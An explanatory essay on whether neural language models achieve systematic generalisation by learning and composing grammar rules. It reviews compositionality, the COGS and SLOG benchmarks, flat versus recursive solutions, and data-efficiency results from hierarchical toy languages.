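# Does composing learned rules explain systematic generalisation in neural language models?

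## What do compositionality, systematic generalisation and modularity mean?

Language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. They perform well on most sentences that don't appear in their training data. One explanation is that a model learns rules of grammar during training, such as the rule that attaches a prepositional phrase ("on the mat") to a noun phrase ("the cat"), and then composes those rules, applying each one wherever a larger sentence needs it. This explanation contains three claims: that the model reuses its rules across contexts (modularity), that it applies them to phrases inside other phrases (hierarchy), and that this reuse causes its success on new sentences. A model could reuse rules without nesting them. It could also do both but succeed for another reason, such as having seen very similar sentences before.

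### The principle of compositionality

According to the principle of compositionality, the meanings of an expression's parts and the way those parts combine determine the meaning of the whole. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) open the grammar chapter of their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with a Groucho Marx joke that shows why the combination matters: "One morning I shot an elephant in my pajamas." Every word means the same thing on both readings, which differ only in whether "in my pajamas" goes with the shooting or with the elephant.

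The usual argument for the principle is that people understand most sentences the first time they hear them, so they must already know something that determines what a new sentence means. The obvious candidate is knowledge of the sentence's words and structure. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it leaves room for exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) cites an estimate of about 25,000 English idioms, phrases like "kick the bucket" whose meaning does not follow from the meanings of their words.

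In 1970 the logician Richard Montague gave the principle a precise form. Each syntactic rule, which builds a larger expression out of smaller ones, has a semantic rule as its partner, which builds the meaning of the larger expression out of the meanings of the smaller ones. For a rule that joins two expressions, $a$ and $b$, this comes to:

$$m(F(a,b)) = G(m(a),m(b))$$

Here $F$ is the syntactic operation, $m$ is the function that assigns each expression its meaning, and $G$ is the matching operation on meanings. Combining expressions with $F$ and then finding the meaning of the result gives the same answer as finding the meaning of each expression and then combining those meanings with $G$. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property a homomorphism.

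Take "the cat on the mat". Let the meaning of "cat" be the set of all cats in some situation, and the meaning of "on the mat" the set of all things on the one mat there. The syntactic rule puts "the", "cat" and "on the mat" in a row. Its semantic partner takes the set of cats, keeps only those that are also on the mat, and then, because the determiner is "the", returns the single animal left over. In a room with three cats, "the cat" alone picks out nothing definite, while "the cat on the mat" can still pick out one of them. A further pair of rules handles "the cat on the mat froze" by checking whether that animal is among the things that froze. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) has a simpler case of the same step, in which "walk and sing" means the overlap between the set of walkers and the set of singers. (Montague's own theory is more abstract about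 noun phrases. It treats each one as a set of properties, so that "every cat" and "the cat" have the same kind of meaning.)

The principle of compositionality describes a language, not how a person or a machine processes it. It is also easy to satisfy if there are no restrictions on what counts as a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compositionality includes a mathematical result that any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by replacing the old meanings with new objects from which the old ones can be recovered. Calling a language model "compositional" is therefore almost uninformative unless one specifies the parts and the rules.

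### A grammar of five rules

A phrase-structure grammar lists the ways in which phrases can consist of smaller phrases and words. This one covers a small piece of English:

```
S  → NP VP
VP → V (NP)
NP → Det N
NP → Det N PP
PP → P NP
```

The first line means that a sentence (S) can consist of a noun phrase (NP) followed by a verb phrase (VP). The round brackets in the second line mark an optional part, since some verbs take an object and others do not. Det stands for a determiner such as "the", N for a noun, V for a verb, P for a preposition and PP for a prepositional phrase. With brackets to show the nesting, "the cat on the mat froze" comes out as:

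```
[S [NP the cat [PP on [NP the mat]]] [VP froze]]
```

The noun phrase "the cat on the mat" contains another noun phrase, "the mat". The fourth rule uses a PP, and the fifth rule builds a PP from an NP, which may come from the fourth rule. So the grammar can produce "the cat on the mat in the hall", "the cat on the mat in the hall of the house", and longer phrases with no fixed limit. Linguists call a rule recursive when its output can serve as its own input in this way.

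The brackets also show that the cat froze, because "the mat" is inside a phrase whose main noun is "cat". In the string of words, though, "mat" is right next to "froze" and "cat" is three words further away. A reader or program that takes "mat" for the thing that froze has made an attraction error.

### Systematic generalisation, lexical and structural

A learner shows systematic generalisation when it correctly handles new combinations of familiar parts. Many papers call this compositional generalisation, although compositionality itself is a property of a language. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made systematic generalisation a central issue in 1988, when they argued that neural networks could not account for it.

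Kim and Linzen (2020) built *COGS*, the test that much of the later research uses, which separates two kinds of novelty. One is lexical generalisation, which puts a known word into a grammatical position where the learner has not seen it. In the COGS training data, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and at test time the learner has to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". The subject-verb-object pattern is familiar, and only the use of this noun as an object is new. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, compare this to filling in fixed templates.

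Structural generalisation means handling sentence structures that do not appear in the training data. In COGS's object-to-subject PP test, prepositional phrases (PPs) modify only objects during training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), but they modify subjects in the test sentences ("The cake on the table burned"). In another structural test, the training sentences nest PPs up to two levels deep, and the test sentences nest them three to twelve levels deep.

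None of these tests checks whether a learner knows when a rule doesn't apply. English speakers say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but reject "Emma donated the museum the book", although "give" allows both patterns. Kim and Linzen left such cases out on purpose, so a learner would lose no points for applying every rule everywhere.

### The COGS task and exact match

COGS stands for "compositional generalization challenge based on semantic interpretation". The learner receives an English sentence and has to write out its logical form, a formula that spells out who did what to whom. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, a later revision of the benchmark, spell out the target for "The cake on the table burned". In the same format, "The cat on the mat froze" becomes:

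```
*cat(x_1) ; *mat(x_4) ; cat.nmod.on(x_1,x_4) AND freeze.theme(x_5,x_1)
```

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x_1 is the cat, x_4 the mat and x_5 the freezing. An asterisk marks a noun with "the". The part with "nmod.on" ("nmod" is short for "noun modifier") means that the cat is on the mat, and the last part means that the cat is the theme of the freezing, the thing that undergoes it. An attraction error would change one digit in the last part, giving freeze.theme(x_5,x_4), which means that the mat freezes.

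The training set has 24,155 examples and the generalisation set has 21,000, a thousand for each of 21 kinds of novelty. Kim and Linzen score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the target, symbol for symbol. This is simple but sometimes too strict. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, note that exact match rejects a formula that lists the same facts in another order or renames its variables consistently. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues use semantic exact match, which ignores both differences.

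Requiring an exact match made little difference to the score in one of Funakura and colleagues' experiments, which used a different set of sentences and formulas in a standardised layout. A pretrained model called T5-Base matched the target exactly in 67.4% of cases, and an automated theorem prover judged 68.9% of its answers logically equivalent to the target. The gap is presumably small because a model trained on one fixed layout rarely departs from it. COGS also fixes its layout. But some fixed layouts can be harder to learn than others, and comparing scoring methods does not measure that difference.

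### What a transformer computes

The learners in these experiments are mostly transformers, the network design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original design). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically 12 to 96 or more according to an earlier draft of the same textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

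Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already there, so a word's vector gathers information about its context as it moves up the stack. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three new vectors for each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the token at position $i$ it compares the query with the key of each token $j$ up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

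$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, predicting "are" rather than "is" after "cabinet" requires information about the plural subject, "keys", several words back. A head that gives "keys" a high weight at "cabinet" can bring that information forward.

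The model converts the last vector at the top of the stack into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Most large language models are decoder-only, meaning that a single stack reads the text and continues it, and each position has access only to earlier tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as one of the most widely adopted designs, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also calls it "GPT-like". An encoder-decoder model has two stacks. The encoder reads the whole input, with attention running in both directions, and the decoder writes the output token by token using the encoder's vectors.

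Kim and Linzen trained an encoder-decoder transformer from scratch on COGS alone. It was tiny by current standards, with two layers in each stack, four heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters. Results from such models do not necessarily hold for a large decoder-only model trained on much of the internet.

Nothing in either design corresponds to a noun phrase. Kim and Linzen contrast neural networks with hand-built parsers, which generalise compositionally because people wrote the rules into them. If a transformer has a rule for prepositional phrases, it must have learned it during training.

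### Having a rule, reusing it, nesting it, and seeming to have it

Suppose a transformer gives the right logical form for "The cake on the table burned". The claim that it has learned the PP rule can mean several things, and some small imaginary learners help to distinguish them.

Suppose a learner has a rule for attaching prepositional phrases (PPs) only to objects. Kim and Linzen write such a rule as NP_obj → NP PP, in contrast to the general NP → NP PP that they expect of children. The rule lets the learner interpret "Noah ate the pizza in the oven" even if it has never seen "the pizza" combined with "in the oven", but the learner can't apply it to a subject. If the learner also had a separate rule for subjects, it would give the same answers as a learner with one shared rule, although it would still not reuse either rule across positions. To tell these two learners apart, an experimenter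 has to withhold one position from training, as COGS does, or look inside the network for a module, a part that performs one function wherever the sentence needs it.

A learner can reuse rules (modularity) without being able to nest phrases (hierarchy). If a single flat rule, NP → Det N P Det N, replaced the fourth and fifth rules of the grammar above, a learner could apply it to both subjects and objects and so pass the object-to-subject PP test. But the learner could not handle "the cat on the mat in the hall", because the rule allows only a determiner and a noun after the preposition.

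A learner may also have the fully recursive rule and fail to show it. People lose track of deeply nested sentences, and Kim and Linzen, following Noam Chomsky, put this down to limited memory rather than to a gap in their grammar. A network could in principle work out the right structure and then write down the wrong variable number, which exact match would score as a complete failure. (That was rarely what happened in Kim and Linzen's experiments. Only 0.5% of the errors on deeper nesting had the right structure with wrong numbers.)

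The reverse case causes more trouble, because a learner can behave as if it had the recursive rule when it has nothing of the sort. For the five-rule grammar, three instructions are enough:

- The first noun in the sentence is the subject.
- The first noun after the verb, if there is one, is the object.
- Each preposition links the noun before it to the noun after it.

This procedure is a flat solution, meaning that it matches patterns of word classes in sequence without building phrases. It still gives the same answers as the grammar on every sentence the grammar can produce, at any depth. Kim and Linzen concede in an appendix that a finite-state machine, which has no means of nesting, can likewise handle the recursive structures in COGS. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) goes further and presents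 a flat program, written in a language designed to mirror what transformers can compute, that interprets deeply nested PPs correctly without ever applying the recursive rule.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, make a related distinction between compositional behaviour and compositional representation. They read earlier studies as showing that the representation is necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient. They seem right that it is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is doubtful if "representation" means nested phrases, since Bruns's program handles, without them, the kind of test that is supposed to require them.

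The flat procedure works because the grammar is small. It fails on sentences with relative clauses, such as "the cat that the dog saw froze". The first noun, "cat", still names what froze, but the dog did the seeing.

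## Why would learning one rule be enough for every noun phrase?

A learner that memorised sentences one by one would need far more data than any learner gets. Bruns works through an example in an appendix. "A teacher gave the child a book" has the pattern NP verb NP NP, where each NP is a determiner and a noun. With two determiners ("a" and "the"), 100 nouns and 10 suitable verbs, the number of different sentences with this one pattern is:

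$$2^3 \times 100^3 \times 10 = 80{,}000{,}000$$

A learner that treated every sentence as a separate fact would have to see all 80 million, but one that already knew which words are determiners, nouns and verbs of giving might need to see only a single sentence. From that sentence it could learn that the first NP is the giver, the second the recipient and the third the gift, and then put any other nouns in those places.

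COGS has a larger vocabulary, with 403 common nouns and, by Bruns's count, more than 20 verbs that fit this pattern. With 400 nouns and 20 verbs, the pattern allows $2^3 \times 400^3 \times 20$, or about 10 billion, sentences. Even if all 24,155 COGS training examples had this pattern, a learner would see about one in 424,000 of the possible sentences.

Besides the single example, the learner needs to see each of the roughly 420 words at least once to find out its class. The number of appearances needed grows by addition, whereas the number of sentences grows by multiplication.

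None of this requires nested phrases. Bruns himself classifies a model as flat if it represents word classes and matches patterns of them. So the 80 million sentences give us reason to expect word classes and reusable patterns in a language model, but they aren't yet evidence for hierarchy.

### What the recursive rule adds

Two determiners and 400 nouns give 800 simple noun phrases, such as "the cat". Suppose there are three prepositions: "in", "on" and "beside". Each further level of nesting adds a preposition and another simple noun phrase, which makes 3 × 800 = 2,400 possible additions. The number of noun phrases with $d$ levels of PPs is therefore:

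$$N(d) = 800 \times 2400^d$$

This gives 1.92 million noun phrases at depth 1 ("the cat on the mat"), about 4.6 billion at depth 2 ("the cat on the mat in the hall"), and about $3 \times 10^{43}$ at depth 12, the deepest level in COGS. The formula also counts odd phrases like "the cat on the cat", which COGS leaves out. A single rule, NP → Det N P NP, produces all of these phrases from the simple ones. Since the result is always an NP, it can go wherever an NP can go.

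These totals combine two reductions in what must be learned, one from knowing word classes and one from using rules. Counting patterns of word classes isolates the second. In NP verb NP NP, each of the three NPs can have any depth from 0 to 12, so a learner with a separate template for every combination would need 13³ = 2,197 templates for this one kind of sentence. It would need three rules if it learned a recursive rule for each position, and one if it learned a general rule for all positions.

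Nesting accounts for nearly all of that saving. Going from three rules to one saves little data, but it lets a learner interpret a PP in a position where it has never seen one. The count doesn't show that the learner must nest phrases, because a flat solution can be just as compact.

### How few sentences cover the grammar

Bruns also measured how soon every rule has been used in the training data. He used grammar coverage, a measure from software testing. It is the share of a grammar's expansions (the ways it can rewrite one category as others) that occur at least once in a sample of sentences.

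The first 21 sentences of the COGS training set cover 71% of the expansions, and the set reaches full coverage by its 55th example. When Bruns shuffled the set 1,000 times, the median number of examples needed for full coverage was 77. He also chose 21 sentences of his own. The 19 without PPs or embedded clauses covered 92.3% of the expansions, and the other two, "a boy painted the girl in a house" and "the girl noticed that a boy painted the girl", covered the rest.

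These figures ignore vocabulary, so they apply to a learner that already knows the word classes. More importantly here, they apply only if the learner can represent the rule. Only one of Bruns's 21 sentences contains a PP, and that PP modifies an object. This one example is enough under the measure, which assumes that the learner can treat "the girl in a house" as an NP and use it anywhere an NP can go. Bruns warns that the measure is misleading on this point. A learner without the recursive rule may need to see PPs in each position separately.

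Even a learner that can represent the general rule may not learn it, because the object-only rule fits COGS's training sentences equally well. Full coverage means only that every rule has appeared at least once, so narrower rules may still fit the data. Which rule the learner acquires depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some rules over others that fit the same data.

### The explanatory argument

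The case for rules in language models can be set out in four steps:

1. English has a rule by which a noun phrase with a PP is itself a noun phrase and can occur wherever noun phrases occur.
2. A learner that has this rule, and applies it reliably, interprets PPs correctly in positions and at depths that its training data lack.
3. Language models interpret PPs correctly in such positions and at such depths.
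4. Therefore, language models have the rule.

The first premise is standard in linguistics, although some researchers doubt that unlimited recursion is part of how people process language. Kim and Linzen cite evidence that people can understand three to five levels of embedded clauses, and that English texts rarely go beyond five. The argument doesn't need unlimited depth, because working for a few levels is enough to distinguish a rule from memorised templates.

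The best evidence for the second premise comes from systems with composition built in. Weißenhorn and colleagues compared two such parsers, LeAR and the AM parser, with ordinary neural networks on COGS. LeAR reached 98.9% on the generalisation set. The AM parser, which predicts a piece of meaning for each word and then fits the pieces together, reached 98.4%, but only with pretrained word vectors and a larger training set that had 100 examples instead of one for each rare word that COGS tests. With the standard training set, the same version averaged 78.3%, and its scores varied widely between runs. A system that combines phrases in the right way may not score highly if it has learned too little about the words.

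The evidence from people is more indirect. Kim and Linzen cite an experiment in which children just under three heard an invented verb in eight active sentences and could then use it in the passive. They also searched a collection of speech addressed to children and found over 100 PPs modifying objects but only 13 modifying the subjects of statements. So children hear a few examples of the subject pattern, and Kim and Linzen say nobody has tested whether people would generalise without any.

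The third premise is an empirical claim about particular models, and success at lexical generalisation is not enough to support it.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, so how much success should count in favour of the rule depends on how likely that success would be without it. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that a model has the nested rule, $F$ the hypothesis that it has a flat solution, and $E$ its success on a test. Bayes' rule then gives:

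$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid F)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(F)}$$

If a flat solution would pass the test just as often, the first fraction on the right is 1, and passing does not change the odds. So a good test is one that flat solutions tend to fail.

Only an intervention, such as disabling the part of the network that applies the rule, can directly test whether the rule causes the network's success.

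### What the rule predicts

If a model learns one general rule from prepositional phrases that modify objects, it should also interpret them when they modify a subject ("The cat on the mat froze"), a recipient ("Emma gave the cat on the mat a cookie") or the subject of an embedded clause ("Noah said that the cat on the mat froze"). Accuracy might fall slightly because the sentences are longer, but the position itself should make no difference. A second prediction about modularity is that training examples in one position should improve the model's performance in the others.

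A model that has learned hierarchy as a recursive rule from prepositional phrases nested up to two levels deep should also handle a third level, then a fourth. Errors may build up as sentences get longer, so the model need not score perfectly at depth 12. But a sudden collapse in accuracy between depths 2 and 3 would be hard to reconcile with a recursive rule, because the third level uses the same step as the second.

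### How much data does it take to discover the rules?

The savings described so far assume that the learner has already found the rule. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of artificial languages, called the Random Hierarchy Model, to study how many examples a neural network needs to find the rules.

Each string in one of these languages starts as one of $n_c$ class labels. The label is replaced with a group of $s$ symbols, chosen from $m$ equally likely groups. Each symbol is then replaced in the same way, and after $L$ levels the string has $d = s^L$ symbols. The replacement rules are random, except that no two symbols may produce the same group. A network is given only the final string and has to predict the label it started from. The groups that can replace a symbol are its synonyms, much as "the cat" and "the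 dog on the mat" are both noun phrases.

For $s = 2$, $L = 3$ and $n_c = m = 8$, strings are eight symbols long and there are $8^8$ of them, or about 16.8 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with more layers than the language has levels learned the task from about this many examples:

$$P^* \simeq n_c m^L$$

That comes to 4,096 in this case. For strings of length $d$, $m^L$ equals $d^{\ln m / \ln s}$, a fixed power of $d$, while the number of possible strings grows exponentially with $d$. Networks with only two layers needed a large fraction of the possible strings.

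The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. Synonyms occur equally often with each label, so a learner can find them by counting. For a given label, $m^L$ chains of choices lead to the groups that can occupy a given place in the string. With $v$ symbols per level there are $mv$ such groups, so each gets $m^L/(mv)$ chains on average. Chance differences between groups have a relative size of about one over the square root of that number, and these differences are the signal. Among $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ combine a given label with a given group in that place, and the sampling noise is about one over the square root of this second number. The signal becomes visible when the two are equal:

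$$\frac{P}{n_c m v} = \frac{m^L}{m v} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = n_c m^L$$

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they replaced groups with synonyms and found that the deeper layers stopped responding to the change at about the training-set size the network needed to learn the task. The network had come to represent the category instead of the particular symbols. Second, they built languages with hierarchical rules but no correlation between groups and labels. Deep networks did little better than guessing on these languages, even when trained on more than 90% of all strings. So for a network to learn the rules, they have to produce statistical patterns that it can detect in small pieces of the string.

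Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved part of this result in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that a deep convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, can learn such languages from roughly $m^L$ examples. Their proof requires the network to be trained one layer at a time and to have layers that match the grouping of the symbols.

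### What the Random Hierarchy Model leaves out

The mathematics depends on strong simplifications, which Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) list in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*: every string has a tree of the same shape, no group of symbols is ambiguous, each level has its own vocabulary of the same size, and every symbol has the same number of equally likely rules. The separate vocabularies matter most for noun phrases. Because a symbol from one level never occurs at another, no rule can apply to its own output, so the Random Hierarchy Model has no recursion.

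The training and test strings also come from the same language. A network that learns from 4,096 strings and handles the other 16.8 million generalises to new combinations of familiar parts. But no test string is deeper than the training strings, or places a kind of phrase in a position where the researchers deliberately left it out of training. The scaling result therefore supports the claim that discovering shared rules reduces the data a network needs, but does not test structural generalisation.

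Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, tested transformers on new combinations of known rules from the Random Hierarchy Model. The scores Liu compares between conditions measure how much a layer's attention varies with a symbol's place in the tree, not how often the models were right, so they are weak evidence that the models composed the rules.

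Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues trained networks on a task closer to language modelling, predicting the last symbol of a string from the others. Convolutional networks improved faster with more data than transformers did. The researchers attribute this to convolutional networks processing neighbouring symbols together and using the same weights at every position, which matches how the strings are generated. Transformers therefore don't automatically need less data when the same rule applies in many places.

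*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) drops two of the simplifications. Its rules can produce two or three symbols, so trees vary in shape and a string can have more than one analysis. The number of examples needed still grew only as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules, and experiments with convolutional networks and transformers matched the predicted growth. However, all branches of a tree still have the same depth, and the paper leaves recursive rules to future work.

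Another way to look for reuse is to train a model on part of a grammar before training it on the whole. If the model reuses what it has learned, this pretraining should help it learn the whole grammar. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) found that pretraining improved final performance only in models that were tiny relative to the grammar, although it consistently produced internal representations that better reflected the grammar's parts. Larger models apparently performed just as well without pretraining, which suggests that representations closer to the grammar don't always improve performance.

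### When attachment depends on the words

In COGS, a PP always modifies the noun immediately before it. In real English, it can attach elsewhere. In "Emma saw the man with the telescope", either the man or Emma may have the telescope. "Emma saw the man with the beard" has the same word classes in the same order, but it only makes sense if the man has the beard. The number of analyses also grows quickly as PPs are added. "Emma saw the man in the park with the telescope" has five. If "in the park" describes the man, "with the telescope" can describe the park, the man or the seeing. If "in the park" describes the seeing, "with the telescope" can describe the park or the seeing. A third PP raises the total to 14.

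Kim and Linzen deliberately left out prepositional phrases that attach to the verb, though they acknowledge that human readers would sometimes prefer that reading. In their grammar, "The cat ate the cookie on the mat beside the table" can only mean that the mat is beside the table.

A serious objection to the idea that one rule is enough is that the rule allows a prepositional phrase to modify a noun but doesn't determine when it does. That depends on at least the verb, its object, the preposition and the noun after it. With 20 verbs, 400 nouns and three prepositions, there are 20 × 400 × 3 × 400 = 9.6 million combinations. A model therefore seems to need much of the data that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Its success on new sentences might then come mainly from what it has learned about particular things, such as telescopes and beards.

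A defender of rules can reply that grammar supplies the possible analyses and their meanings, while knowledge of words and context selects one. A learner doesn't have to see all 9.6 million combinations, because similar words behave alike, so what it learns about "telescope" can also apply to "binoculars". Parley and colleagues' results give this reply some support. In their languages, a pair of symbols can be a whole phrase or part of a longer one. Networks still learned the task, because correlations across larger stretches of the string help to determine which it is. But that ambiguity comes from chance overlaps between random rules rather than from what words mean. The results show that ambiguity need not prevent a network from learning hierarchical rules, but they don't show that models learn English this way.

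The reply also makes failures harder to interpret. A model that misreads a sentence with a PP may lack the rule, or it may have the rule and choose the wrong analysis. Subjects largely avoid this problem. In "The cat on the mat froze", the PP comes before the verb and has only one noun in front of it, so it can only modify "cat". A second PP makes the subject ambiguous again. In "The cat on the mat beside the door froze", either the cat or the mat could be beside the door. For models trained on ordinary English, a single PP on a subject is therefore a cleaner test of the rule than deeper nesting.

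## Do transformers apply the prepositional-phrase rule in new positions and at new depths?

In experiments between 2020 and 2023, small transformers trained from scratch learned to use familiar words in new positions, but they nearly always failed when a prepositional phrase (PP) modified a subject for the first time or when PPs were nested more deeply than in training. Pretrained models did better on some of the same tests, though how much better depended heavily on the answer format.

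This line of testing began with SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions such as JUMP JUMP. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. When they split the 20,910 possible commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the new commands right. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 or more, the best network got only 20.8% right. Supplying the correct answer length raised this to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem. SCAN's grammar has no recursion, so the test can't show whether a network nests phrases.

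On COGS, Kim and Linzen's transformer scored 96% on new sentences of the same kinds as its training sentences, but only 35% on the generalisation set. Some later papers give 63% for the same model. Weißenhorn and colleagues' comparison shows that the higher score comes from a larger training set, with 100 examples of each rare word. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) breaks the 63% down by type and shows that the extra examples helped only with lexical generalisation. The transformer averaged 73% on the 18 lexical types and 0% on all three structural types: the object-to-subject PP test, deeper PPs and deeper embedded clauses.

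Because 18 of the 21 types are lexical, a model can score 86% on COGS while getting every structural case wrong. T5, a pretrained encoder-decoder transformer, scored 83% overall and 0% on the object-to-subject PP test.

### When the answer is a tree or a list of word classes

COGS's logical forms have an unusual format, with numbered variables and a fixed order, so a model might understand a sentence and still fail to write its formula. To check this, Yao and Koller replaced the formulas with either the sentence's syntax tree, written with brackets, or its sequence of word classes, such as Det N V for "The cat froze".

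They fine-tuned T5 and a similar pretrained model, BART, on each version. On the object-to-subject PP test, T5 scored 5% with trees and 0% with word classes, and BART scored 0% with both. A parser with built-in tree structure scored 84% with trees. The sentences in this test are no longer than those in training, so length can't explain why T5 and BART failed.

The word-class result is hard to blame on a missing rule for nesting, because labelling words requires no nesting. A lookup table that gives each word its most common class in the training data scored 92%. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 wrote:

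```
correct:  Det N P Det N P Det N V
T5:       Det N V Det N P Det N P Det N
```

T5's answer has eleven labels for nine words and treats "on" as a verb. The same answer would be correct for a sentence like "The baby saw a tray in the house on the hill", which follows a pattern familiar from training. T5 seems to have repeated an output sequence it had often produced before. So a score of 0% on this test doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a general prepositional-phrase rule, because the error can arise while the model is generating its answer.

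Yao and Koller also looked for where the information gets lost. Small classifiers trained on the output of BART's encoder could recover the phrase structure of COGS sentences, but the decoder had not learned to use that information for new structures. Adding the syntactic structure to BART's input left its score on the object-to-subject PP test at 0%.

In the last variant, the model had to answer questions in ordinary English about COGS sentences. T5 did well on the structural cases, but every model tested struggled with a harder version that required choosing between possible structures.

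### More layers, and practice at composing

If each layer of a transformer can combine only a limited amount of material, deeper networks might be better at building phrases. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with decoder-only models of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Adding layers normally adds parameters, so they narrowed the feed-forward networks to keep the total the same within each size. They pretrained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned it on COGS.

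Deeper models generalised better, even when Petty and colleagues compared them with shallower models that predicted text equally well. But accuracy on COGS levelled off after four to six layers, and nearly all of the gain was in lexical cases. The deepest models, which had up to 32 layers according to Bruns, still failed the structural cases.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead. They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. Each input contained worked examples showing what the words meant in that task, followed by a new instruction. Because memorising fixed meanings didn't help, the network had to learn to take each word's meaning from the examples and combine it with the rest of the instruction.

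Meta-learning worked very well for new words. In one SCAN test, the training set contains "jump" only on its own, and the network has to interpret commands such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, while the one with meta-learning got 0.22% wrong. On COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87% for the lexical types, but it was 100% for the three structural types.

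This is probably because swapping word meanings gives a network practice with new words in old structures, but not with new structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that this kind of training helps when a new task resembles the practice tasks. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They gave each practice task its own randomly generated grammar, and the resulting network got 77.8% of answers right on instructions that needed longer outputs than the worked examples, compared with 72.5% for people.

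### SLOG: more positions and more depths

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS from three structural types to 17, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Its training set of 32,755 examples adds relative clauses ("the cat that froze"), questions such as "What did Emma see?", and phrases nested four levels deep. It also includes 100 standalone noun phrases that contain a prepositional phrase, such as "the cat on the table", as a hint that such noun phrases don't belong only in object position. The scoring ignores the order of the facts and the choice of variable numbers.

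They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, T5, the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA (a decoder-only language model), and the AM parser. A model that has learned one general PP rule from objects should also be able to use it on recipients and subjects. The transformers' accuracy, in per cent, depended greatly on the position:

| Test sentence | From scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
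| A fish was given to a cat on the mat | 95.5 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat | 22.9 | 50.5 | 75.5 |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish | 4.5 | 9.7 | 36.3 |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.9 |

In the second sentence, the models often treated the fish as the thing on the mat. Li and colleagues point out that a narrower rule, which attaches the PP to the noun phrase right after the verb, would produce the same reading. That rule fits all the training sentences with an object. In the last two sentences, "mat" comes between the verb and a noun that the model has to connect with it, "fish" in the first of the two and "cat" in the other. When the PP modified the subject, the models often made attraction errors.

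The training set has PPs nested up to two levels deep and exactly four levels deep. All three transformers scored between 93.1% and 98.9% at depth 3, which was missing from training, so they weren't storing a separate template for each depth. At depths 5 to 12, they scored only between 13.1% and 20.6%.

Some of this drop is due to length. The longest answer in training has 229 tokens, and no transformer got a single nested PP right when the correct answer was longer. But even within that limit, the scores were only 29.3% for the transformer trained from scratch, 37.0% for T5 and 46.0% for LLaMA. Depth seems to matter too, although very long answers may have been rare in training. The result counts against a flat solution as much as against a recursive rule, because either would also work at depth 5.

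SLOG also tests centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held." The reader has to match "chased" with "dog" and "held" with "cat", from the inside out. All three transformers scored 0% on depths 5 to 12, including the cases with short enough answers.

### Parsers with the rules written in

The AM parser uses neural networks to interpret individual words and identify which ones belong together, and fixed rules to combine them. A neural tagger assigns each word a piece of meaning with empty slots, such as a slot in "froze" for the thing that froze. A second neural network predicts a tree that connects the words. Two fixed operations then assemble the meaning. Apply fills a slot, for example by making the cat the thing that froze, and Modify attaches a description, such as "on the mat", to "cat".

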